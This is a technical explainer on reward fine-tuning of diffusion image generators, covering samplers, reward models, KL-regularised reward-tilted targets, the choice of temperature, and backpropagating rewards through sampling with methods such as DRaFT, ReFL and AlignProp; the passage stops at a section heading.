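# Reward-tilted distributions in diffusion models: reward fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and their costs

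## Diffusion models, rewards and fine-tuning

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images, video or sound by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Many text-to-image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, work this way. Reward fine-tuning trains an existing diffusion model further to shift its outputs toward those that score well on some measure of quality, called the reward, while keeping them close to what the model produced before.

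Suppose a company has an image generator that, given the prompt "three red apples on a blue plate", produces four apples or a red plate. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong counts and wrong colours among the typical failures, and attributes them to a training objective that rewards likelihood on broad internet data rather than faithfulness to a prompt. The company also has a preference model, a second network that scores how well an image suits its prompt, and wants the generator's images to score higher.

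Maximising the reward alone tends to give poor results. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, point out that reward networks are open to adversarial examples, inputs that get a high reward for no good reason, and that this causes strange artefacts in the images. The usual aim is therefore a compromise, in which the probability of each image under the base model (the generator before fine-tuning) is multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

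### Training and sampling

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe, DDPM for short, that much later work builds on. Take a clean image x_0 from the training set, pick a time t between 1 and T, and mix in Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε, where a_t² + b_t² = 1

The fixed numbers a_t and b_t set the proportions of image and noise. (Many papers write ᾱ_t, or plain α_t, for a_t². That α is unrelated to the temperature α of reward fine-tuning, which is the weight on staying close to the base model.) Ho and colleagues used T = 1000. On their schedule, a_t falls to about 0.28 by t = 500 and to less than 0.01 by t = 1000, when almost nothing of the image remains.

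The network, written ε_θ with θ for its weights, receives the noisy image, the time and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt. It has to guess the noise. The loss is the average squared error of the guess over images, times and noise draws:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Each training step needs only one image, one time and one draw of noise, so training does not require running the whole chain of denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, x_0 is a compressed code for the image, and a separate decoder turns the denoised code into pixels.

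This loss is a simplification that improves the images but slightly worsens the model's bound on log probability. Ho and colleagues start from a bound on the log probability of the training images, in which each time t has its own weight, and then drop the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this made the bound slightly worse (3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70, where lower is better), but FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

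Generation runs the other way, from pure noise x_T down to x_0. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a single update that covers a whole family of samplers. To go from time t to the next lower time s:

x̂_0 = (x_t − b_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / a_t

x_s = a_s x̂_0 + √(b_s² − σ_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z

The upper line solves the noising formula for the clean image, using the network's guess in place of the true noise. The lower line adds noise back to that estimate, at the level for time s. Part of this noise is the predicted noise, and the rest is a fresh Gaussian draw z. The parameter σ_t sets the split, but the total variance is always b_s². One choice of σ_t gives the DDPM sampler. Setting σ_t = 0 gives the DDIM sampler, which adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image. The time s need not be t − 1. By skipping times, DDIM produced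 good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM with the same trained network.

### The score, and why fresh noise is optional

It is not obvious that a sampler can add noise or leave it out and still draw from the same distribution. The explanation goes through the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images at time t, written ∇ log p_t(x). At any noisy image it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The noise-predicting network has already learned it, up to a factor:

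∇ log p_t(x) ≈ −ε_θ(x, t) / b_t

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) derives the relation from Bayes' rule. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image. The best guess of the noise averages over all of them, so stepping against that guess moves the noisy image toward their average.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed that every noisy diffusion process has a corresponding noiseless process with the same distribution at each time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for any strength of noise in between. Fresh noise spreads samples from crowded regions into sparse ones, and moving each sample along the score pushes them back. The two effects cancel because they enter the equation for the density as Δp and −∇·(p ∇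 log p), and Δp equals ∇·(p ∇ log p). A sampler can therefore add any amount of noise without changing the distribution at each time, provided it also adds the matching amount of score.

For example, if the "images" are single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, noising leaves that distribution unchanged. In the limit of small steps, the noiseless sampler returns each number unchanged, while the DDPM sampler's output is almost independent of the starting noise. A histogram of the outputs looks the same in both cases. Lu warns against swapping one sampler for the other without checking what one is analysing, since they agree on the distribution at each time but not on the paths between times. Some fine-tuning methods make this mistake.

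The equivalence also assumes an exact score and very small steps. With a learned score and 1000 steps on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues measured an FID of 3.59 for the noiseless sampler and 3.24 for the noisy one under DDPM-type noising. Under another noising scheme, the noiseless sampler had an FID of 15.41 and the noisy one 4.98.

Flow matching, which many newer generators use, changes the mixture and the quantity the network predicts. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, describe the simplest version. With T = 1 and time running from noise at 1 to data at 0, the mixture is a straight line,

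x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε,

and the network learns the velocity along it, ε − x_0, again by squared error. Sampling follows the learned velocity backwards from t = 1, with no fresh noise. The straight lines between random pairs of noise and image cross, however, and where they cross the network can only learn an average direction. As *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains, the paths it follows in sampling are curved for that reason, and so one big step will not do.

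For fine-tuning, the difference between flow-matching and diffusion models is smaller than it looks, because a velocity prediction v can be converted into a noise prediction ε_θ using v = (ε_θ − x_t) / (1 − t), and then into a score. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use this kind of conversion to treat both kinds of model with one set of formulas. The conversion also lets a flow-matching model add fresh noise during sampling, which it normally doesn't do.

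### The probability of a finished image

A language model that writes one token at a time gives the probability of a text as a product of numbers it computes anyway. Diffusion models offer nothing so convenient. When each step adds fresh noise, a great many chains of intermediate images can end in the same picture, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

p(x_0) = ∫ p(x_0, x_1, …, x_T) dx_1 … dx_T

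For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 1000 steps, computing the likelihood exactly means integrating over about three million variables. Ho and colleagues train on the variational bound instead.

Without fresh noise each picture has a single chain, and an exact formula exists. One runs the sampler in reverse from the picture to its starting noise, looks up the Gaussian density of that noise, and corrects for how far the flow stretched or squeezed space on the way:

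log p_0(x_0) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v_t(x_t) dt

Here v_t is the velocity of the noiseless process in the direction of increasing t, and the integral runs from 0 to T. Song and colleagues used the formula to report 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. It works for scoring a test set but is poorly suited to training, because every optimisation step would require running a differential-equation solver, which *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) describes as potentially prohibitive for large models. Another difficulty is that, in practice, one often has to estimate the divergence ∇·v_t with random probes. When the learned score is imperfect, as it always is, a low denoising loss also does not guarantee a good likelihood for the noiseless sampler, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022).

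Fine-tuning needs the log probability the model assigns to an image. Preference training uses it to raise the probability of a preferred image relative to a rejected one. Policy gradients, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, need the gradient of the log probability of whatever the model has just produced. A common workaround is to use the log probabilities of single sampling steps. When σ_t is above zero, x_s is drawn from a Gaussian with known mean and variance, so its log probability is a squared distance plus a constant. This fails when σ_t is zero, so a flow-matching model needs a noisy sampler for the method to work.

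### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

People are much better at choosing between two images than at scoring images out of ten. So developers show annotators two images for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network r(x) to give the preferred image a higher score. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are widely used examples. Each takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, but they differ in the underlying network and in whose choices they were trained on.

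The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the formula assigned to the annotator's choice. Here that loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more.

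The formula depends only on the difference between two images' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every image for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 means little by itself. One extra point multiplies an image's odds of winning by e, about 2.7, unless the developers rescaled the output afterwards. Rewards from different networks can therefore be on quite different scales, and a setting that suits one may be far too strong for another.

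A reward model only estimates what people would choose, and it is most reliable on images like those it was trained on. This is the practical reason for keeping the fine-tuned generator close to the model it started from.

### KL divergence and LoRA

The usual measure of "near" is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. For a fine-tuned distribution q and a base distribution p_base it is the average, over images from the fine-tuned model, of how much more probable the image has become on a log scale:

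KL(q ‖ p_base) = E_q [log q(x) − log p_base(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the base model produces photographs and watercolours half the time each, and fine-tuning shifts this to 90% photographs. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is then 0.37 nats. The order matters, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. If the fine-tuned model stops producing watercolours, the divergence rises only to 0.69 in the original order but becomes infinite in the swapped order. Fine-tuning methods mostly penalise the divergence in the original order. The penalty is therefore very large for images that the base model would never make, but fairly small when whole kinds of image go missing.

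The formula contains log probabilities of finished images, which raise the problem already described. Practitioners can instead use the divergence between the two models over the whole denoising path. When the sampler adds fresh noise, this divergence reduces to a weighted sum of squared differences between the two networks' predictions, which is easy to compute. It is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images, so it is a conservative substitute.

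LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. For a 1000 × 1000 weight matrix W, it adds the product BA of a 1000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 1000 matrix, so it trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves memory only on gradients and optimiser state, because the full network still has to run. Switching the correction off also recovers the base model, which the KL penalty needs for comparison, without storing a second copy.

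### What the practitioner has to decide

The company that wants three apples in its images now has four decisions to make. First, it has to choose a reward and a temperature α, which together define the target distribution and set how far the company will depart from the base model for a given gain in score. Second, it has to choose a training method. Some methods need a reward network that passes gradients back to the image, so they don't work with a yes-or-no check on the number of apples. A company that has only pairs of preferred and rejected images may not need a reward model at all. Third, it has to decide how to check the result, because a higher score from the network it trained against is weak evidence of better pictures. Fourth, it has to decide whether to train at all. It could instead draw eight images per prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the weights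 unchanged and may well be cheaper for a generator with few users.

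## Defining the reward-tilted target and choosing its strength

A reward r and a temperature α together fix the distribution that fine-tuning aims for:

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

p_base(x) is the base model's probability for the finished output x. The constant Z is the average of exp(r(x)/α) over the base model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. In a text-to-image model, the formula applies to each prompt separately, so every prompt has its own Z.

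Plenty of other formulas would also favour high rewards. The reason for this one is that it exactly solves a simple problem, which is to find the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average reward of q's outputs. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the base model, with α converting nats into reward points. At α = 0.5, a change that adds one nat of KL improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point.

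### Deriving the tilt

Lu proves the result in a few lines. Start by writing out the KL divergence inside J:

J(q) = E_q[r(x) − α log q(x) + α log p_base(x)]

Then take the logarithm of the definition of p* and solve it for the reward:

r(x) = α log p*(x) − α log p_base(x) + α log Z

Substituting this into J cancels the two p_base terms and leaves

J(q) = α log Z − α E_q[log q(x) − log p*(x)] = α log Z − α KL(q ‖ p*)

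Z does not depend on q, and the remaining KL divergence is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only maximiser, and the maximum is α log Z.

The last line also shows that the penalised reward of any distribution q is exactly α KL(q ‖ p*) below the optimum, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising KL(q ‖ p*).

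The proof requires Z to be finite. If the base distribution is a standard normal and the reward is x², Z is finite only when α is above 2, and below that the objective has no maximum. This problem does not arise for images, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and a continuous reward network is bounded on that range.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs.

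| Output | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, α = 1 | Tilted, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.912 |

At α = 1 the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75. Dividing by Z gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 at a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, so J is 0.56, compared with 0.35 for the base model. Always producing C would give the maximum reward of 2, but its KL divergence is 3.0 nats, so J would be −1.0.

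At α = 0.25 the exponentials are 1, 55 and 2981. The average reward rises to 1.91 and the divergence to 2.5 nats. The first 0.46 points of reward added a quarter of a nat, while the next 1.10 added 2.3 nats. In general, the reward gained per extra nat equals α at every point as α is lowered, so choosing α amounts to choosing when to stop trading divergence for reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that sweeping the strength traces out the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so no other distribution with the same divergence has a higher average reward.

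The other example has outputs that are single numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution N(0, 1), with the number itself as the reward. Completing the square gives

exp(−x²/2 + x/α) = exp(1/(2α²)) · exp(−(x − 1/α)²/2)

The tilted distribution is N(1/α, 1), which is the base bell curve shifted to the right. Its average reward is 1/α and its KL divergence from the base is 1/(2α²), so halving α doubles the reward and quadruples the divergence. At α = 0.25 the mean is 4, which the base distribution exceeds about once in 30,000 draws. The spread stays the same. In the three-output example, a strong tilt reduces variety by concentrating probability on the single best output, but this example has no best output.

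### What follows from the definition

Most of the practical consequences come from comparing two outputs, since Z then cancels:

p*(x) / p*(y) = [p_base(x) / p_base(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/α)

An output that the base model never produces stays impossible after tilting, whatever its reward. A real generator rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but an output a million times less likely than another needs a reward about 14α higher to become equally likely. If the company's generator almost never paints exactly three apples, only a very strong tilt will make it do so reliably.

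As in the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences in reward matter, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't affect the target, even if it varies between prompts. But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.

The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. If the network overrates an image by half a point, that image's odds relative to correctly scored images rise by a factor of 1.6 at α = 1, 7.4 at α = 0.25 and about 150 at α = 0.1.

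Suppose output C is such an error. The network scores it 2, but people find it worthless, so its true reward is 0. The base model's average true reward is then 0.25. Tilting at α = 1 raises this to 0.39, because B also becomes more likely. At α = 0.25 it drops to 0.08, while the average measured reward is 1.91. The highest average true reward the company could reach with this faulty reward is about 0.40, near α = 0.76.

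Language models show the same rise and fall. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the score from a stronger evaluator first rose with the training reward and then declined, despite a KL penalty, when the training reward was heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were not vanishingly rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can do arbitrarily well on the penalised objective while its true quality is hardly better than the base model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalised optimum does improve true quality.

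### Choosing α

α is in units of reward, so the effect of a setting such as α = 1 depends on the reward. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, fine-tuned a text-to-image model and used three networks to score its images before and after. Average scores rose from 0.274 to 0.398 on HPSv2, from 0.997 to 1.416 on ImageReward and from 21.58 to 22.87 on PickScore. At α = 1, gaps of those sizes multiply an image's odds by 1.13, 1.5 and 3.6. The same α therefore barely tilts the generator with HPSv2 but tilts it noticeably with PickScore, although the change in the images is the same.

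Mammadov and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the reward's gradient to the typical size of the base model's velocity. They report that without this step they would have to retune the strength by orders of magnitude for each reward. Another remedy is to fix the KL divergence and adjust α to reach it. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) does this for diffusion models that choose actions instead of producing images. It adjusts the temperature at every training step, using the shifted-Gaussian formula from the example above to estimate the divergence. A KL target carries over from one reward to another more easily than α does. The target must still be chosen, and how many nats are safe depends on how good the reward model is.

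The α in a configuration file may also differ from the one the model ends up with. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds that DiffusionNFT, a fine-tuning method with a strength parameter β, has an effective α of β/2. The paper also notes that tilts accumulate if the trainer repeatedly replaces the reference model with the latest fine-tuned one. Four exact rounds at α = 1 multiply the base probabilities by exp(4r), the same as one round at α = 0.25. In the three-output example, those four rounds would leave output C at 91%, even though α = 1 looks mild.

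The choice of α is ultimately empirical. *Planning with Language and Generative Models* (2026), which applies reward-guided diffusion to the layout of wireless networks, got its best layouts with 1/α between 0.5 and 1.5. Weaker settings lost the reward signal, and stronger ones, according to the paper, amplify errors in the estimated reward. The range is specific to that reward, but the most sensible way to set α is probably a similar sweep, judged by something other than the training reward.

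### The tilt at noisy samples

The definition of p* concerns finished images, whereas a diffusion model works on noisy ones. To connect the two, take images distributed according to p* and add noise to them as in training. The density of the result at time t is

p*_t(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x_t | x_0) p_base(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α) dx_0

By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x_0) p_base(x_0) equals p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t), where p_t is the density of the base model's noisy images. The factor p_t(x_t) does not depend on x_0 and comes out of the integral. What remains is an average of exp(r(x_0)/α) over the clean images that could lie behind x_t. The value function is this average put back on the scale of the reward:

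V_t(x_t) = α log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

With it, the noisy density has the same form as the original tilt:

p*_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/α) / Z

At t = 0 the value function is simply the reward. At t = T the noisy image carries almost no information about the clean one, so the value is nearly constant and the starting noise keeps its usual Gaussian distribution. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the ideal score:

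∇ log p*_t(x) = ∇ log p_t(x) + (1/α) ∇V_t(x)

An exact sampler that used this score in place of the base model's would draw from p*. The base model already provides the first term, so only the second remains to be computed.

In the Gaussian example, the correction to the score has a closed form. Given x_t, the clean number has mean a_t x_t and variance b_t², so V_t(x_t) = a_t x_t + b_t²/(2α) and the correction is a_t/α. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the correction is less than 0.01/α at the start of sampling, 0.28/α halfway through and 1/α at the end. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show that a closed form exists for every linear reward, whatever the base distribution. The tilted score is the base score evaluated at a shifted point, plus a constant vector.

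For weak tilts, the value is close to the expected reward, and the next term in the expansion adds the variance of the reward divided by 2α. As the tilt gets stronger (smaller α), a small chance of an excellent output contributes more to the value. In the three-output example at pure noise, the expected reward is 0.35, but the value is 0.56 at α = 1 and 1.27 at α = 0.25.

The average in V_t must also cover every clean image that noising could have turned into x_t. A noiseless sampler reaches only one image from each x_t, and the starting noise biases fine-tuning methods that overlook this.

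### Why the correction is intractable

For a real image generator and a reward network, there is no formula for V_t or its gradient. The average covers a vast set of images. It can be estimated by running the sampler to the end many times from the same x_t and averaging the results, but this is slow, and it is unreliable because the exponential lets a few images dominate the average. At pure noise and α = 0.25, output C makes up 5% of the base model's outputs but contributes 91% of the average. There is a 36% chance that none of twenty runs produces C, and the estimated value is then about 0.7 instead of 1.27.

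An approximation that needs less compute applies the reward network to the one-step estimate x̂_0 of the clean image. At high noise, x̂_0 is a blurred average of many different images and can be badly biased, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes. That paper trains a network to predict the value directly, by joining the early layers of the diffusion model to the later layers of a reward model. Training one such network took about ten hours on a single GPU. For stability, however, the network learns the expected reward instead of V_t, so its gradient is accurate only where the tilt is weak.

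Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling from some tilted distributions is NP-hard, even with a perfect base score. In their construction, the base distribution is uniform over lists of +1s and −1s, and the reward is highest when a weighted sum of the list is zero. Sampling from the tilt would then solve the partition problem, which asks whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This rules out an efficient general method for arbitrary rewards, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly. The construction is a worst case with extremely large weights, so it does not show that tilting toward an image reward is hard.

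Every method for reaching p* therefore either estimates the value function's gradient or does without it. Rejection sampling, the simplest method that does without it, draws outputs from the base model and keeps each with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The outputs it keeps follow p* exactly (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*). In the three-output example, this keeps 24% of the outputs at α = 1 and 5.5% at α = 0.25. With images, the best outputs are far rarer than one in twenty, so the share kept can become too small to be practical.

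Anil and colleagues also show that keeping the better of two outputs instead still produces a tilt, but log F(r(x)) replaces the reward divided by α. Here F(r(x)) is the share of base outputs that score lower than x. Since this share depends only on how the outputs rank, the scale of the reward no longer matters.

### Other targets

Pure reward maximisation drops the KL term. As α goes to zero, the tilted distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output that the base model can produce. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe that most earlier reward fine-tuning of diffusion models came close to this, because it largely ignored the base model. Without a term that keeps the generator close to the base model, the result depends on when training stops.

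Conditioning on an event is a special case of tilting. If y is a desired property and the reward is log P(y | x), at α = 1 the tilt is Bayes' rule and p* is the distribution of the base model's outputs given y. Guidance during sampling uses the same identity. For a yes-or-no property such as "exactly three apples", the log-likelihood is 0 for yes and minus infinity for no, so the target is the base model's distribution with all the wrong images removed. If the base model gets the count right 20% of the time, the KL divergence is log 5, or 1.6 nats. A reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no is gentler and raises the share of correct images to 40% at α = 1 and 93% at α = 0.25. In both cases the correct images keep their relative probabilities, which is a good reason to prefer conditioning when the requirement is yes or no.

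One can also change what the objective measures. *Flow Density Control* (2025) generalises average reward minus a KL penalty to allow other utilities and divergences. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses this more general form to reward diversity, which is a property of the whole distribution rather than of any single image.

A more radical change replaces the KL divergence with a transport cost, which penalises the distance that samples move. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, point out that no measure of closeness is canonical. In their example, the base distribution has two equal bumps, at −2 and 2, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The exponential tilt at α = 1 cuts the left bump's share from 50% to about 11%. The transport version keeps both shares at 50% and moves each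 sample y to 1 + y/2, so the left bump lands at 0, where the base density is about 3% of its peak. For images, the equivalent might be an in-between picture that the base model would hardly ever produce, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

In September 2026 Mammadov and colleagues turned the idea into a fine-tuning method, with what they call a Wasserstein-tilted target. They had several reasons for leaving the exponential tilt. Existing methods for reaching it convert a flow-matching model into a noisy sampler, then need many small steps per sample. Value estimates are also erratic, because a few high-reward samples can dominate them. Finally, the exponential tilt can only reweight samples the base model already produces.

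They leave the starting noise unchanged, add a steering term u_t to the base model's velocity, and maximise the final reward minus (α/2)∫‖u_t‖² dt. Each starting noise then has its own best endpoint, so the value function no longer contains an average over possible futures.

Mammadov and colleagues compared the two targets exactly, using a standard normal base and a bell-shaped reward with a maximum of 1. With the reward centred at 2, the average reward was 0.88 under the exponential tilt and 0.95 under their target. With the reward centred at 5, where the base model rarely goes, the averages were 0.30 and 0.55. Both targets used α = 1/7, but the exponential tilt's penalty is measured in nats and theirs in units of steering cost. A smaller α would bring the exponential tilt to the same reward, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the two penalties scale differently than that either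 is better.

No tilt can change the relative probability of two outputs with equal rewards. Mammadov and colleagues also count this as a limitation, but for many users it is an advantage. If photographs and watercolours of three apples receive the same reward, the exponential tilt keeps the base model's mix of the two, while the transport target may shift it for reasons unrelated to the reward.

On text-to-image generation with 50 sampling steps, their model reached an HPSv2 score of 0.398. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' Adjoint Matching, which targets the exponential tilt, reached 0.357 with about the same variety. These image runs left one factor out of the reward gradient, so they test the training recipe as a whole more than the choice of target. Their method also has to start from a flow map, a network trained to jump between distant noise levels in one step, and few base models are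 flow maps.

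## Backpropagating the reward through the sampling process

A sampler with T denoising steps makes T network calls with simple arithmetic between them, and every operation is differentiable. It is in effect one very deep network that uses the same weights at every step. If the reward network is also differentiable, an ordinary deep-learning library can compute how the reward of a finished image changes with each of the generator's weights. Training then moves the weights in the direction that raises the reward.

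Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, named this approach DRaFT. It maximises

J(θ) = E[r(x_0)], where x_0 = sample(θ, x_T)

and the average runs over prompts and starting noises x_T. The base model supplies the initial weights but does not appear in the formula.

The reward must have a useful gradient. A yes-or-no check for three apples has none, because a small change to a pixel almost never changes the answer. Sometimes a differentiable reward can be used instead. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores to train a generator to put strawberries in bowls of fruit, and the number of strawberries grew during training. The same reward applied to apples would give the company more apples, but not necessarily three.

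### The chain rule

Write one sampling step as x_{t−1} = f_t(x_t, θ). T here counts sampling steps, usually 25 to 50, and not the 1000 noise levels used in training. The weights affect the finished image through every step, so the gradient is a sum with one term per step:

∇_θ r(x_0) = Σ_t ∇r(x_0) · J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1} · ∂f_t/∂θ

The factor ∂f_t/∂θ is the effect of the weights on the output of step t. Each J_s = ∂f_s/∂x_s is the Jacobian of step s, a matrix that converts a small change in the step's input into a change in its output. The product of the Jacobians of all later steps therefore converts a change in the output of step t into a change in the finished image, and ∇r(x_0) converts that into a change in reward. With 50 steps, the number of Jacobians in a term ranges from 0 for the last step (t = 1) to 49 for the first.

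For a flow-matching model with step size h, each Jacobian is

J_s = I − h ∂v_θ/∂x_s

where I is the identity matrix and v_θ is the predicted velocity. A DDIM step has the same structure, a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of the network's own Jacobian.

The reward can be backpropagated through samplers that add fresh noise, because the noise draws are treated as fixed inputs during differentiation. Clark and colleagues mostly used DDIM and found that a sampler with fresh noise gave similar results. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, the gradient also has to pass through the image decoder.

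### Memory and checkpointing

Backpropagation needs the activations, the intermediate results of every layer, from the forward pass. Keeping them for T steps takes T times as much memory as keeping them for one. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that differentiating through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 1 TB, since ordinary training with one image per batch takes about 20 GB. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the 20 GB includes weights and optimiser state, which need storing only once, but even half a terabyte is far more than a GPU normally has.

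LoRA is one of two measures that reduce the memory needed to backpropagate through sampling. It cuts the trainable weights from about 800 million to 800,000 and, by Prabhudesai and colleagues' estimate, halves the memory to about 500 GB. It cannot save much more because the activations must still be stored.

The other is gradient checkpointing, which deals with the activations:

1. Run all 50 steps forward and store only the noisy latent that enters each step.
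2. Starting from the finished image, take the stored input of the last step and run that step again, this time keeping its activations.
3. Backpropagate through the step, add its term to the gradient and discard the activations.
4. Repeat for the step before it, back to the first.

With checkpointing, only one step's activations are in memory at any time. The stored latents are much smaller, about 16,000 numbers each for a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that checkpointing reduced memory use from 512 GB to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU.

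Full backpropagation with checkpointing takes much more computation than ordinary training. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so backpropagating through 50 sampling steps takes the equivalent of 200 forward passes: 50 for sampling, 50 for recomputing and 100 for the backward passes. An ordinary training step on one noisy image takes the equivalent of three. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) likewise puts the computation for an iteration with 50 steps at around 50 times that of standard training.

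### Exploding gradients

Checkpointing saves memory but computes the same gradient, which still contains a long product of Jacobians. Over 50 steps, a small change grows by a factor of about 117 if each step multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to 0.5% of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9. The early steps can therefore dominate the gradient or contribute almost nothing to it.

Some of this sensitivity would remain even with a perfect network. Suppose the base distribution has two equal bumps at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one dimension the noiseless sampler preserves order, and the product of the Jacobians of its steps equals the density of the starting noise divided by the density of the output. That ratio is about 0.8 in the middle of a bump and about 1,500 at the border between the bumps, where a tiny change in the starting noise moves the output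 from one bump to the other. An image generator has many such borders, for instance between a photograph and a watercolour of the same apples.

Clark and colleagues found that gradient norms grew steeply with the number of steps they differentiated through. Clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, helped with 50 steps, but the results were still worse than with fewer steps. This is probably because clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, which the exploding terms still dominate. When they differentiated through only the last step, training went almost equally well with clipping limits from 0.001 to 1000. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) also measured exploding gradients in plain backpropagation, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and proposed a shortcut through a single step that kept the gradients stable.

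Too strong a reward signal also causes problems. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the full sampling chain, within two epochs the model was producing the same image for every prompt.

### Where to stop the gradient

The usual remedy is to backpropagate through only part of the sampling chain. A stop-gradient operation leaves a noisy latent unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, so no gradient reaches the steps before it. Clark and colleagues show that several methods are the same algorithm with the stop-gradient in different places.

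| Method | Steps that carry the gradient | What the reward network scores |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | all | the finished image |
| DRaFT-K | the last K | the finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | the last one, several times over | the finished image and re-noised, re-denoised copies |
| ReFL | one, chosen at random near the end | a one-step guess of the clean image |
| AlignProp | the last K, with K drawn at random | the finished image |

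ReFL is the oldest of these and comes from *ImageReward* (2023), which also introduced the preference model of that name. ReFL runs the sampler without gradients down to a random late time t, calls the network once with gradients, and skips the remaining steps by jumping straight to the estimate x̂_0, which the reward network scores. The jump has to start late because x̂_0 is blurred at high noise. *ImageReFL* (2025) gives the last 10 steps of a 40-step schedule as the typical range for t. If the range contains only the last step, ReFL and DRaFT-1 are identical.

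DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of DRaFT-1, whose gradient depends on a single noisy latent per image. It adds a little noise to the finished image, as in training, denoises it with one network call and computes the reward gradient again. It does this n times with different noise and sums the gradients. With n = 2, the two extra passes add about 6 forward-pass equivalents to DRaFT-1's 52, which agrees with the roughly 10% overhead that Clark and colleagues report. Training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1.

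AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, draws K uniformly from 0 to 50 for each update, because a fixed K gives no gradient to any step before the last K. Every step then receives some gradient, but later steps receive it far more often. The last step is included in 98% of updates, a step halfway through sampling in about half, and the first step in about 2%.

### The DRaFT experiments

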